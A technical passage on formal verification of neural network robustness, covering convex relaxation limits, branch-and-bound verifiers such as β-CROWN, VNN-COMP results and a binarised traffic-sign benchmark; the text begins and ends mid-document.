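No method that relaxes each ReLU using only its own input h can do better than −0.5 on the example, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region for one ReLU. The missing information is about the two neurons together. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1,

ReLU(h₁) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂

and by the same reasoning ReLU(h₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives

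ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) ≤ 2

With the triangles alone, this sum could reach 3. With the new constraint, the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is the true minimum, so the proof succeeds without splitting into cases.

A multi-neuron relaxation finds such constraints systematically. It takes a small group of ReLUs in one layer and computes the convex hull of their joint behaviour, the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and outputs the group can produce. For the two neurons in the example, the hull has five corners, at (h₁, h₂) = (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 0), and the outputs add up to at most 2 at each corner. The first such method, k-ReLU, handled up to k unstable neurons at a time. PRIMA, from 2022, approximates the hulls to keep the computation feasible on larger networks.

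The 2020 paper *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* still treats one ReLU at a time, but relates the ReLU's output to the neuron's individual inputs instead of to their weighted sum h. The inequality ReLU(h₁) ≤ 1 + x₂ is of this type, so this approach also closes the gap on the example network. In the paper's experiments, a fast bound-propagation algorithm based on this idea gave tighter bounds than any triangle-based method could.

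The computation required limits the use of joint constraints. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs, and the hull of a larger group can have a huge number of faces. Li and colleagues put the computational complexity between lw³ and 2^(lw), depending on how many constraints the user allows. For a network with one hidden layer, the hull of the whole layer gives the exact minimum, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Finding that minimum is therefore as hard as exact verification, which is NP-complete even with one hidden layer.

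### How looseness grows with radius and depth

Within radius ε of (0, 0), the example network's smallest margin is 2.5 − 2ε, so its critical ε is 1.25. The triangle bound is 2.5 − 3ε and the interval bound is 2.5 − 4ε. At small radii all three are positive, so either bound is enough to prove robustness.

| Method | Bound at radius 1 | Proves every radius below | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 | lw² |
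| Zonotopes | −0.5 | 0.833 | lw³ |
| CROWN, DeepPoly, α-CROWN | −0.5 | 0.833 | lw³ per pass |
| Linear programme with triangles | −0.5 | 0.833 | polynomial, but higher in practice |
| Joint constraint on both ReLUs | 0.5 | 1.25 | lw³ to 2^(lw) |

On a larger network, the loss of precision grows with the radius for two reasons. The greatest height of the triangle above the true ReLU is −lu/(u − l), which doubles when l and u double. A larger radius also makes more neurons unstable, and each adds its own triangle.

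Depth loosens interval bounds most. Suppose each layer replaces a pair of values with their sum and difference, as the first layer of the example does, but without ReLUs. Two such layers turn x₁ into 2x₁, so the true range doubles every two layers, while the interval widths double at every layer. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true range. Backward substitution treats linear layers exactly because it collects terms before computing any range.

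It loses precision at the ReLUs, and the losses compound. Suppose the example had a second hidden layer containing a neuron with input ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) − 2.2. This neuron would be off for every input in the square, because the two ReLU outputs never sum to more than 2. The triangles allow a sum of up to 3, however, which puts the neuron's upper limit at 0.8, so the verifier has to treat it as unstable. It then draws a triangle for a neuron whose output is always zero and passes the error on to the next layer. Salman and colleagues list this compounding among the main sources of looseness and expect it to be a particular problem in very deep networks.

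### The convex relaxation barrier in practice

Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit on tightness applies to every verifier that relaxes each activation function separately, including those based on intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly. For ReLU networks, the limit is the bound from the triangle relaxation with the tightest possible l and u for every neuron. It still applies when a verifier optimises slopes, as α-CROWN does, or solves the dual problem, a standard reformulation that turns the minimisation into a maximisation, as some earlier verifiers did. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

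They then measured the ceiling, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classifies MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. It converts the error rates they reported to certified accuracy. The fast method is a single backward pass with slopes chosen by a fixed rule. The exact solver had an hour per image, and the last column counts the correctly classified images for which it found no counterexample.

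| Training | Radius | Fast method | Ceiling | Exact solver | Not falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.84% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96% | 46.63% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| On relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

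The true share of robust images lies between the last two columns. For the ordinarily trained network at radius 0.03, even a perfect triangle-based method would fall short of that share by at least 17 percentage points, and possibly by 45. The first three rows show that radius matters a great deal. For the network trained on relaxation bounds, the exact solver determined whether each image was robust, and the best possible triangle-based result was less than three percentage points below the true share.

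A second experiment compared radii on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius at which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could prove. For networks trained on relaxation bounds, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all the networks. Part of each gap may be due to PGD, since a better attack might have succeeded at a smaller radius. Salman and colleagues got similar results for untrained networks with random weights, which suggests that the relaxations are normally loose unless a network is specially trained.

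These digit networks are much smaller than a typical sign classifier, so their percentages don't apply to sign classifiers, but the pattern has lasted. De Palma (2026) writes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers still can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite years of progress in relaxations and case splitting.

Using several methods can certify more images, since a proof from any sound method is enough. Maleki and colleagues combined two methods on MNIST: a linear relaxation and a semidefinite one, which also constrains products of neuron values and is usually tighter but much slower. The semidefinite method alone certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. Running the linear method first, and the semidefinite one only on the remaining images, certified 36% in 72 minutes, against an upper limit of 48%. The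 combination certified more because the semidefinite solver sometimes failed to converge on images that the linear method could certify.

### Limits that training cannot remove

Salman and colleagues' percentages are for particular networks, and they changed greatly when networks were trained differently. Some theorems are stronger because they cover every ReLU network that could do a given task.

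Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle one belongs to one class and the outer two to another. A network can be robust around each point at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbours. They proved that interval arithmetic can't verify this for a ReLU network of any size or shape. Robustness up to radius 1 means the output must be zero at both −1 and 1. They show that whenever a network has the same output at two such points, the interval bounds also reach that output for some smaller box strictly between them. So the interval bounds always fail to prove robustness for some box around the middle point with a radius below 1.

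The impossibility arises only when the proved regions have to extend to the boundary between classes. Baader and colleagues cite a theorem from 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that the network's interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. For the three points, this means that intervals can verify some network at radius 0.99. But the theorem gives neither the network's required size nor a way to train it, and size matters. Mirman and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer, intervals can't verify radius 0.5 for nine or more points that are 2 apart and alternate between two classes, although robust one-hidden-layer networks exist for any number of such points.

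Baader and colleagues asked a similar question about tighter relaxations, namely which functions some network can compute with exact bounds on every box. They considered functions made of finitely many straight pieces. When such functions have a single input, intervals can be exact for every one that only rises or only falls, but not for every convex one. CROWN and the triangle relaxation can be exact for both kinds, and multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for all single-input functions made of finitely many straight pieces.

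The triangle relaxation can be inexact even for the maximum of two inputs, x and y. The obvious network computes this as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network for this function gives exact bounds on every box of inputs either. Many convolutional networks contain max-pooling layers, which take the maximum of neighbouring values. However, a robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound on the classification margin, so a network with a large enough margin can tolerate the error.

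Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly, even with many inputs, but they can't bound every network exactly if they relax one layer at a time. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example in which the first layer has two ReLUs with outputs u₁ and u₂. Some inputs produce (2, 0) and others (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair of outputs that can occur. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces and where the function is 0. A method that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't give a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it considers together.

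Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues proved that if a method handles any fixed fraction of the layers at once, short of all of them, its error can be arbitrarily large on some networks. They build these networks by taking one like the example above and inserting layers that pass their input through unchanged between its two halves, until no joint constraint can reach from one half to the other. They have checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

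This theorem is weaker in one respect than the ones about intervals and triangles, because it shows only that bad networks exist. Mao and colleagues also proved that any ReLU network can be rewritten as one that computes the same function on the box and for which the best one-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction isn't practical, since it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance, but it means that training could in principle find networks without this problem. For existing networks, Mao and colleagues see more promise in combining multi-neuron relaxations with case splitting. They proved that, under their stopping rules, the best one-layer relaxation never needs more cases in the worst splitting order than a method that relaxes each neuron separately, and that on one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly.

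## Combining bounds with case splitting

On the example network, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness, and exact enumeration has to check four on/off patterns. Branch and bound combines the two approaches by first bounding the margin over the whole box, then splitting the box into cases only if the bound is too low. Mixed-integer solvers have long worked this way, using a linear programme to bound each case. Most leading verifiers now use fast methods from the CROWN family instead, which can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

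### The algorithm on the example network

1. The verifier runs an attack such as PGD. If the attack finds a counterexample, the property is false and the search ends.
2. It computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
3. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron and splits the box into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. It can also cut the range of one input in half instead.
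4. It bounds the margin in each case. It discards a case if the bound is positive or if no input meets the case's conditions, and keeps the others on a list of open cases.
5. It takes a case from the list and repeats steps 3 and 4. An empty list means that the property holds. The search can also end with a counterexample or a timeout.

The example network has h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2.5 − ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂). In each case, if a split has determined a ReLU's state, the verifier replaces the ReLU with 0 or its input h. Otherwise, it replaces the ReLU with the top edge of its triangle.

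| Case | Lower bound on m | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split on h₁ |
| h₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | proved |
| h₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split on h₂ |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | proved |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | proved |

Three proved cases cover the square, one fewer than the four on/off patterns, because h₁ ≤ 0 needed no further split. The saving is trivial here, since the verifier computed five bounds to get it. But on a network with 60 unstable neurons, a case that the verifier proves after ten splits eliminates 2⁵⁰ patterns. In the worst case the number of cases is still exponential, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

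The order of the splits matters a great deal, because splitting on a neuron that hardly affects the margin produces two cases about as hard as the original. A common rule, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the highest estimates, computes the bounds after each split, and picks the neuron that gives the best bounds. In *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), switching from BaBSR to FSB on a small CIFAR-10 network cut the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

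### Adding the split conditions to the bound

In the table above, the lowest point of each linear function happens to satisfy the conditions of its case. Often it doesn't. Take the one-input margin from the previous section,

m(t) = 0.25 + ReLU(t) − t/2, with t between −1 and 1

In the case t ≤ 0, the ReLU is off and m = 0.25 − t/2. CROWN minimises this over the whole interval and gets −0.25 at t = 1, which is outside this case. Here the verifier could shorten the interval. But the input of a hidden neuron is usually a combination of thousands of pixel values, and a condition on it cuts the box at an angle, so what remains is no longer a box.

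β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, adds a multiple of the condition to the bound. If t ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, then βt is at most zero, and so

m ≥ 0.25 − t/2 + βt = 0.25 + (β − ½)t

With β = ½, the bound is 0.25 for every t in the interval, which proves the case. In a deeper network, each split neuron gets its own β, and the verifier adds the term when its backward pass reaches that neuron's layer. The result is still a linear function of the pixels, so one formula gives its minimum over the box. The verifier then adjusts the βs and the slopes α of the lower lines together by gradient ascent. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time. Wang and colleagues proved that if the limits l and u on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear programme that includes the split conditions.

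The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. Suppose one split requires t ≥ 0.5 and another requires t ≤ −0.5. Adding β(0.5 − t) and β(t + 0.5) raises the bound by β, so the bound grows without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the case. Branch and bound with plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions and needs a linear-programme solver to be complete, while with β-CROWN it is complete without one.

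The speed at which a verifier computes bounds affects how many properties it can settle before timing out. On the small CIFAR-10 network, an older verifier that used the BaBSR splitting rule with linear programmes examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN with the same rule examined 500 times as many cases in a tenth of the time, and timed out on 6%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the older verifier's timings came from its own developers.

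Splitting also overcomes the convex relaxation barrier, because each split replaces a neuron's triangle relaxation with an exact line. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network on 200 images at radius 0.3. CROWN certified 1.0% of them, and PRIMA, which uses joint constraints on several neurons, certified 44.5%. β-CROWN certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image, close to the 76.5% that attacks showed to be the most any method could certify. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, CROWN certified 21.5%, PRIMA 38.0% and β-CROWN 46.5%. The upper limit there was 65.0%, so 18.5% of the images remained undecided.

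### Cutting planes

A tighter initial bound reduces the number of splits needed. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that fast verifiers timed out on some problems that a general mixed-integer solver could finish quickly, sometimes without splitting. The solver's advantage came from cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra linear inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some of the relaxation's spurious solutions do not. The constraint ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) ≤ 2, which closed the gap on the example network in the previous section, is a cut.

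Cuts can also involve the on/off variables of the mixed-integer encoding. Zhang and colleagues write z = 1 for on and z = 0 for off, the opposite of the encoding shown earlier. Two neurons with inputs t − 0.5 and −t − 0.5 can never both be on, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. This cut rules out setting both variables to 0.6, which a relaxation with fractional z values might otherwise do.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GCP-CROWN, assigns each cut a non-negative multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split. The cuts can link neurons in any layers. A mixed-integer solver generates them on the CPU, with its own splitting turned off, while the GPU works through the cases. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the standard oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds per problem. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

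General solvers struggle to produce useful cuts for large networks. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from cases the verifier has already proved safe during the search. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. Any remaining counterexample must have neuron 1 off or neuron 2 on, which gives the cut (1 − z₁) + z₂ ≥ 1. This cut removes real inputs as well as spurious ones, but the verifier has already proved those real inputs safe. A cut is most useful when the proof depended on only a few of the splits that led to the case, because the cut then also applies in other branches of the search.

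### Clipping the box, and when to split inputs

Every split could in principle tighten the limits l and u on the hidden neurons. Recomputing them for every case is usually too slow, so verifiers tend to compute them once at the start and reuse them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster way to update them, which α,β-CROWN adopted for the 2025 competition.

The example network shows how it works. The first bound was m ≥ 0.5 − x₁. It is too low over the whole square, but it does prove that the margin is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Only the strip from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 1 still needs a proof. In that strip, h₁ and h₂ range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2, so the top edge of each triangle drops to 0.8h + 0.4. The new bound is

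m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(h₁ + h₂) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x₁

which is at least 0.1. The proof succeeds without a single split.

Relaxed clipping, as Zhou and colleagues call it, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains every input the constraints allow. Conditions from neuron splits can also serve as constraints. For one constraint, a simple formula gives the new limit for each pixel, and the verifier then updates the limits on all the hidden neurons from linear bounds it has already stored. On a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for computing the limits afresh. Complete clipping is slower but gives tighter limits. It keeps the constraints themselves and optimises a multiplier for each one, separately for every neuron it selects.

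The table shows the effect of complete clipping on three sets of problems where the verifier splits inputs. LSNC concerns the stability of neural controllers, and NN4Sys concerns networks inside databases and other computer systems.

| Problems | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
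| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

Reducing the number of cases doesn't always save time. On NN4Sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took much longer, while relaxed clipping finished in 1,166 seconds. The number of proofs hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks. Clipping helped more on a very hard query about a drone controller, where complete clipping found a proof in 29 hours, while α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days.

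All these networks suit input splitting because they have few inputs, or their properties vary only a few. Each part of a split box is still a box, so the verifier needs no multipliers, and a single cut can narrow the range of every neuron. On the example network, cutting x₁ at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three parts with lower bounds of about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1, which is as good as splitting neurons. An image has too many pixel values for input splitting to work, so verifiers normally split neurons when the property allows every pixel to change.

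Clipping helps there too and combines well with cuts, though the gains are modest. Of 200 CIFAR-100 problems from the competition, attacks disproved 32, leaving 168 that could still be true. β-CROWN proved 119 of these. Adding the BICCOS cuts raised this to 121, adding clipping instead raised it to 126, and adding both raised it to 131, which left 37 undecided.

### Learning clauses and tracking sets

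NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logic problems. Such a program records each combination of choices that led to a contradiction so that it never tries that combination again. In NeuralSAT, the choices are whether each ReLU is on or off. If no counterexample can have neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, the verifier stores the clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is on". In any later case where neuron 1 is on, it deduces that neuron 2 is on too. The BICCOS cut above contains the same information, but BICCOS uses it to tighten a numerical bound rather than to make logical deductions.

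A verifier can also reuse clauses in later queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proved that a clause from one query remains valid for any query on the same network with a smaller set of inputs and the same or a narrower definition of unsafe output. This suits the search for an image's critical ε, which queries the verifier at one radius after another. If the verifier finds a counterexample at 4/255, the combinations it had already ruled out at that radius stay ruled out at 2/255, but clauses from a proof at 2/255 may be wrong at 4/255. In tests on three kinds of task, reusing clauses made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

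Two other tools, nnenum and NNV, work forwards with star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set describes a layer's possible values as a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors. In a zonotope each multiple ranges from −1 to 1, while in a star set the multiples can be constrained by any linear inequalities. A linear layer transforms the centre and vectors but leaves the inequalities unchanged, so this step is exact. At an unstable ReLU, the tool can either split the star in two, one for each state, which is also exact, or keep a single star and add the triangle's inequalities, which is faster but looser. On the example network, exact splitting ends with four stars, one for each triangle of the square.

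NNV first searches for counterexamples, then tries loose approximations, then tighter ones, and uses exact splitting only if those fail. When a property is false, the exact method can construct the complete set of counterexamples instead of just one. But the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, and finding the exact range of a neuron within a star requires solving linear programmes.

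### What the competition measures

Developers usually test their own tools on problems they choose, which makes published timings hard to compare. At VNN-COMP, the organisers instead run every tool on the same problems, with networks in the ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB. Each team picks one of three rented machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, and the other two have fewer CPUs but include a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of problems) sets its time limits, which may total no more than six hours.

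A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn, which discourages guessing. If tools return different results, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. Speed within the time limit earns no bonus. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

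The rules make the comparison fairer but not neutral. Teams may tune their settings to each benchmark, although NeuralSAT's developers don't. Participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed several, including the two largest sets of colour photographs.

The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report these results for seven of the thirteen tools.

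| Tool | Main approach | Proved | Falsified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | splitting with β-CROWN, cuts | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | mixture, including splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | splitting with clause learning | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 1,149.5 |
| SuperSimple | attack and bounds, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |
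| nnenum | star sets | 683 | 695 | 489.3 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of all the instances. Vibecheck came close behind it, although its two developers at Stony Brook University had it written by an AI coding tool, Claude Code, in two months. NeuralSAT scored lower than PyRAT despite finding more proofs, partly because it lost points for incorrect results.

SuperSimple is the natural baseline for measuring what splitting adds, because it stops without an answer if PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN all fail to settle an instance. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Attacks alone are evidently enough to refute most false properties in the competition, but proving most of the true ones takes something stronger than a single bound.

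However, the gap of 1,982 to 544 overstates the value of splitting. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks exclude the instances that CROWN-style bounds could prove, to make the sets more challenging. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 389. Plain bounds would have proved some instances on the full set of test images.

SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so it could compute less within each time limit. It settled no instances on eight of the benchmarks. One of these was Metaroom, a set of indoor images on which eight other tools each proved at least 90 of the 100 properties, so SuperSimple's failure there may have had more to do with software or computing power than with the lack of splitting. Without those eight benchmarks and the other two filtered ones, α,β-CROWN leads by 1,341 proofs to 544, or about 2.5 to 1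 instead of 3.6 to 1. Even that lead isn't due to splitting alone, since α,β-CROWN also uses cuts and, on small networks, mixed-integer programming.

The benefit also varies widely between benchmarks. On CORA, a set of image classifiers with short time limits, α,β-CROWN proved 25 properties and SuperSimple proved 21. On a set of digit classifiers under simulated image shearing, α,β-CROWN proved 64 and SuperSimple 53. On safeNLP, a set of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved 418 and SuperSimple 161.

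## Verification experiments on traffic-sign networks

The competition has included a set of traffic-sign classifiers since 2023. Its results for 2023, 2025 and 2026 contain many counterexamples to the classifiers' robustness but no proofs of it. In experiments outside the competition, α,β-CROWN has proved some sign classifiers robust at small radii, but those networks mislabel at least a fifth of the test images. It proved almost nothing about more accurate networks, probably because the graphics cards ran out of memory.

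### The binarised benchmark

Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, describe how they built the competition's benchmark. They trained three binarised networks on GTSRB. Almost all the weights in these networks are −1 or +1, and the activation function is not ReLU but

sign(h) = 1 if h ≥ 0, and −1 if h < 0

Each weight needs only one bit, so the networks suit cheap, low-power hardware. The largest takes up 226 KiB, about a thirtieth of what it would need with 32-bit numbers.

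| Image size | Parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy on GTSRB | On Belgian signs | On Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% | – | – |

The real-valued parameters belong to batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values between layers and is used in the 64 × 64 and 48 × 48 networks but not the 30 × 30 network. The last two columns cover only the kinds of sign that the foreign datasets share with GTSRB. Even on those signs, accuracy drops by 7 to 15 percentage points, and a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover that drop.

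For each network, Postovan and Erașcu picked three test images at random and wrote a robustness query for each image at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. For example, if a pixel value is 24 and the radius is 10, the query allows any value from 14 to 34. The sample is small because the resulting 45 queries, at 480 seconds each, use up the six hours that the competition allows for a benchmark.

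Earlier verifiers for binarised networks could not handle networks like these. Postovan and Erașcu mention a 2018 method that translated binarised networks into Boolean satisfiability problems, but it handled only networks without convolutions, on MNIST digits. In 2021 another group extended Marabou to support sign functions and tested it on small pictures of clothing, using a network that was 70.97% accurate. That version couldn't process binarised convolutions either. According to Postovan and Erașcu, no tool from the 2022 competition could handle their benchmark.

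The difficulty of verifying these traffic-sign networks has been attributed to the number of parameters, inputs and classes, and to the lack of zero weights. The number of parameters probably matters least. In the 30 × 30 network, 1,003,104 of them are in the final linear layer, which adds no cases to check. The cases come from the two convolutional layers, which feed 12,544 and 23,328 sign functions. The sign function is also much harder to handle than ReLU.

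### Why the sign function is hard to bound

Suppose the input h of a sign function can lie anywhere between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The smallest convex region around its graph has four corners, at (l, −1), (0, −1), (u, 1) and (0, 1). At h = 0, this region allows every output from −1 to 1.

The triangle around an unstable ReLU gets smaller as l and u approach zero, so a small radius makes the relaxation more precise. The region around the sign function gets narrower but keeps its full height of 2. Two one-input margins show the difference, with t between −ε and ε:

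m(t) = 0.5 + ReLU(t) − ReLU(t)

m(t) = 0.5 + sign(t) − sign(t)

In each formula, the last two terms stand for two separate neurons that compute the same function. Both margins are always 0.5. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately gets a lower bound of 0.5 − ε/2 for the first margin, which is positive at every radius below 1, and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 for the second, however small the radius is. Exact duplicates are rare in real networks, but neighbouring positions in a convolution share many pixels, so their neurons may often change sign together.

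A smaller radius still helps by making fewer neurons unstable. Each first-layer neuron in the 30 × 30 network adds and subtracts 27 pixel values. This sum can change by up to 27 in either direction at radius 1, and by up to 405 at radius 15. The neuron is unstable if its original sum is closer to zero than this maximum change.

Each class score in this network is a sum of 23,328 terms, each −1 or +1. If one neuron in the last hidden layer flips, the lead of one class over another changes by 4 if the two classes give that neuron different weights, and otherwise stays the same. A relaxation that lets every unstable neuron take its worst value independently can therefore lower the computed lead by up to 4 per neuron, or by more than a thousand with a few hundred unstable neurons.

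Splitting on a neuron determines its sign exactly, just as it determines the state of a ReLU. The sign function also fits easily into a mixed-integer programme, since it is already a choice between two values:

y = 2z − 1, with l(1 − z) ≤ h ≤ uz and z ∈ {0, 1}

If z can be fractional, these conditions describe the same four-cornered region as before, so the solver starts from an equally loose bound and may have to split on many neurons. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that α,β-CROWN needed a licence for the Gurobi solver on the traffic-sign benchmark, which suggests that it used a mixed-integer encoding there.

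Gradient attacks have a different problem, which is that every pixel passes through sign functions before it affects the scores. The sign function is flat except at zero, where it jumps and has no derivative, so the margin stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and plain PGD has no direction to move in.

Training runs into the same difficulty. The usual solution is to treat the sign function during training as if it had a nonzero slope for inputs near zero. An attack can use the same substitute, but the resulting direction may not lower the margin. An attack can also try out changes to the input without using gradients.

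The 2026 results fit this explanation. SuperSimple, the basic tool that relies on PGD to find counterexamples, found 85% as many as α,β-CROWN across the regular track but none on the traffic-sign benchmark. However, it ran without a graphics processor, and its developers may not have adapted it to sign functions, so the result can't be attributed to missing gradients alone.

### Three years of counterexamples

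The table shows how many of the 45 instances each tool falsified. A dash means the tool does not appear in that year's results for the benchmark.

| Tool | 2023 | Penalised answers in 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | 43 | 36 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | – | – |
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 22 |

The 2023 figures come from Postovan and Erașcu. Their summary gives a range of 6 to 36 solved instances per tool, apparently after subtracting penalised answers from the counts in the table. Judging by the scores, those counts already exclude penalised answers, since α,β-CROWN's score of −60 equals 39 correct answers at 10 points each minus three penalties of 150 points. Marabou won the benchmark with 30 points because it made only one mistake, although it found fewer than half as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN. Seven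 tools took part in the competition that year, but Brix and colleagues' list of participants shows that the three missing from the table did not enter this benchmark.

Postovan and Erașcu did not yet know what had caused the penalised answers, which were either incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding errors are one possible cause. A tiny error in a hidden neuron normally changes a ReLU network's scores only slightly, but in a sign network it can flip the neuron's output, which may change the label. A verifier and the organisers' reference program can therefore disagree about the same image.

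Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN falsified all but two of the traffic-sign instances. PyRAT also entered every benchmark that year but settled none of these instances.

The drop from 43 to 36 a year later may reflect a stricter rule rather than a decline in α,β-CROWN. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a condition by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the image had to lie exactly inside the box. A tiny step outside the box could flip a neuron, so the stricter rule may matter more for sign networks than for others. The organisers may also have used different images.

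### Which radii remain open

Ladner and colleagues list each tool's time on each instance but not the radius. The instances seem to come in blocks of five, one block per image, with the radius increasing within each block. Within a block, α,β-CROWN's times nearly always fall from one instance to the next, as expected if counterexamples are easier to find in larger boxes. The following breakdown of the 2026 results assumes that the instances are ordered this way.

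| Radius | Falsified by α,β-CROWN | Slowest success | Falsified by Vibecheck | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 9 | 316 s | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 of 9 | 246 s | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 of 9 | 4.0 s | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 2.7 s | 7 | 0 |
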